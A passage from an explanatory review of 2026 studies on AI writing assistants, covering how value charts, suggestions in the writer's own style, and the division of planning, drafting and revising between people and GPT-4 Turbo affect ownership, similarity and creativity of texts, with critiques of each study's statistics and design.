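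Even the evidence for the significant drop is weaker than it appears, because the test treated each person's two texts as independent. If people's reliance on the AI in one text correlated with their reliance in the other at above roughly 0.4, the drop would not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

The same group's essays were also less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.462 compared with 0.531 for people who saw no charts. Essays from the other two groups that saw charts were more alike than those of people who saw none, with averages of 0.581 and 0.596. As in Agarwal and colleagues' study, the similarity test treated far more scores as independent than there were writers, so its very small p-value is weak evidence of a difference.

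The texts themselves provide some support. The first author sorted them by theme and found personal details in 60.3% of texts from the group with the significant drop, compared with 38.8% of texts from people who saw no charts. One writer, for example, described an elf who mysteriously delivered new Christmas pyjamas. Requests for leave stayed vague in every group. The researchers didn't measure quality, so it isn't clear whether readers would prefer the more personal texts.

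If the charts worked, they probably did so as a general reminder that an AI can have a point of view. Most of the suggestions people saw were neutral towards the values in the charts, so a warning about those specific values would have been little help. A future experiment could compare the charts with a plain reminder to write in one's own words.

### Help on request, in the writer's own style

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested whether an editor could preserve people's sense of ownership while suggesting sentences to them. Each of the 176 participants wrote a business email alone, a project proposal with AI suggestions for the next sentence, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style and tone coach. Half of the participants also supplied a sample of their writing. GPT-4o summarised the sample's style in five traits, such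 as tone and formality, for the assistant to match.

The first two results columns in the table compare each assisted task with the unassisted email. The third compares people whose suggestions matched their style with people who received ordinary suggestions.

| Outcome | Proposal, generic suggestions | Cover letter, "Emma" | Suggestions in the writer's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
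| Workload (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | No significant change |
| Quality (1 to 7) | −0.28 | No significant change | No significant change |
| AI's share of the text | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

As in Welzel and Vincent's experiment, each form of help came with its own task, so the first two columns can't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the task.

The result for personal style is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned who got it. But those people also had to supply a writing sample, and the extra effort may have made them feel more invested.

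Matching the writer's style increased both the AI's share of the text and the writer's sense of ownership. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the suggestions felt like extensions of the writer's own expression. It could also mean that the AI's influence is harder to notice when its suggestions sound like the writer. This is an improvement for someone who mainly wants a comfortable way to write, but it could make matters worse for a teacher who wants students to find their own words.

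Zhang and colleagues recommend five design patterns:

- **Help on request:** the assistant offers text only when the writer asks for it.
- **Short suggestions:** each one is at most a sentence long.
- **The writer's voice:** the assistant adapts to a sample of the person's writing.
- **A coach's role:** the assistant helps with tone and audience and doesn't pose as a co-author.
- **An explicit step to accept text:** suggestions appear in grey until the writer presses a key or button to accept them.

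The experiment provides direct evidence only for the third recommendation. Every assisted task had help on request, short suggestions and a step to accept text, so the researchers couldn't compare ownership with and without these features. They acknowledge this and base those recommendations partly on earlier research. Accepted text also turns black like the rest of the draft, so the draft no longer shows which words came from the assistant.

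Help on request may not suit everyone either, since writers have to realise they need it. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a week-long trial of assistants that offered higher-level support without being asked. Writers could customise this support and used the settings to plan ahead. They thought the timing was good when the support matched what they were trying to do. This suggests that writers might welcome an unrequested question about their argument where an unrequested sentence would interrupt them, although the trial didn't compare the two.

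### Which part of the work to leave to a person

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the writing of short stories into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw only the prompt and the material needed for that stage. People did every stage of some versions, and GPT-4 Turbo did every stage of others. In the rest, people did one kind of work and the AI did everything else. In total, 333 people contributed to 427 versions of stories, and 227 others rated them for creativity.

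The all-AI stories got higher creativity ratings than the all-human ones (5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35) but were much more alike. The table shows the diversity of the final versions, calculated as 1 minus the average embedding similarity between stories written from the same prompt.

| Work done by people | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
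| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

The paper attributes the 0.40 to reviewing in one place, but its other results make clear that the figure is for revising. Human reviewers added no significant diversity. They could only comment, and the AI reviser often ignored their comments.

People's planning and drafting added similar amounts of diversity at first, but more of the planners' contribution survived the AI's revisions. A separate analysis of the all-human and all-AI chains suggests why. The AI mostly reworded and elaborated what was already there, while people more often cut or transformed parts of the story. If the AI treats a human plan the same way, it will change the wording but keep the events.

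Li and colleagues favour having people do the planning because it added diversity while keeping creativity close to the all-AI level. Among the mixed chains, stories revised by people had the lowest average creativity, at 4.54, but the differences were not significant. With only about 24 stories in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Revision also had an advantage, since people revised each story twice but planned it only once.

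People reported similar levels of creative contribution in every role, but reviewers enjoyed the work less than those who wrote drafts.

People can easily plan before using an assistant, and planning can be combined with rewards for originality, which helped pitch writers keep their work varied. But the planners in this experiment handed over their plans and did no further work on the stories. In ordinary use, the person who made the plan would also read the AI's draft and could drop the plan in favour of the AI's ideas. A direct test would have people plan first, then write and revise with an assistant, and would compare how much of each plan remained in the final text.
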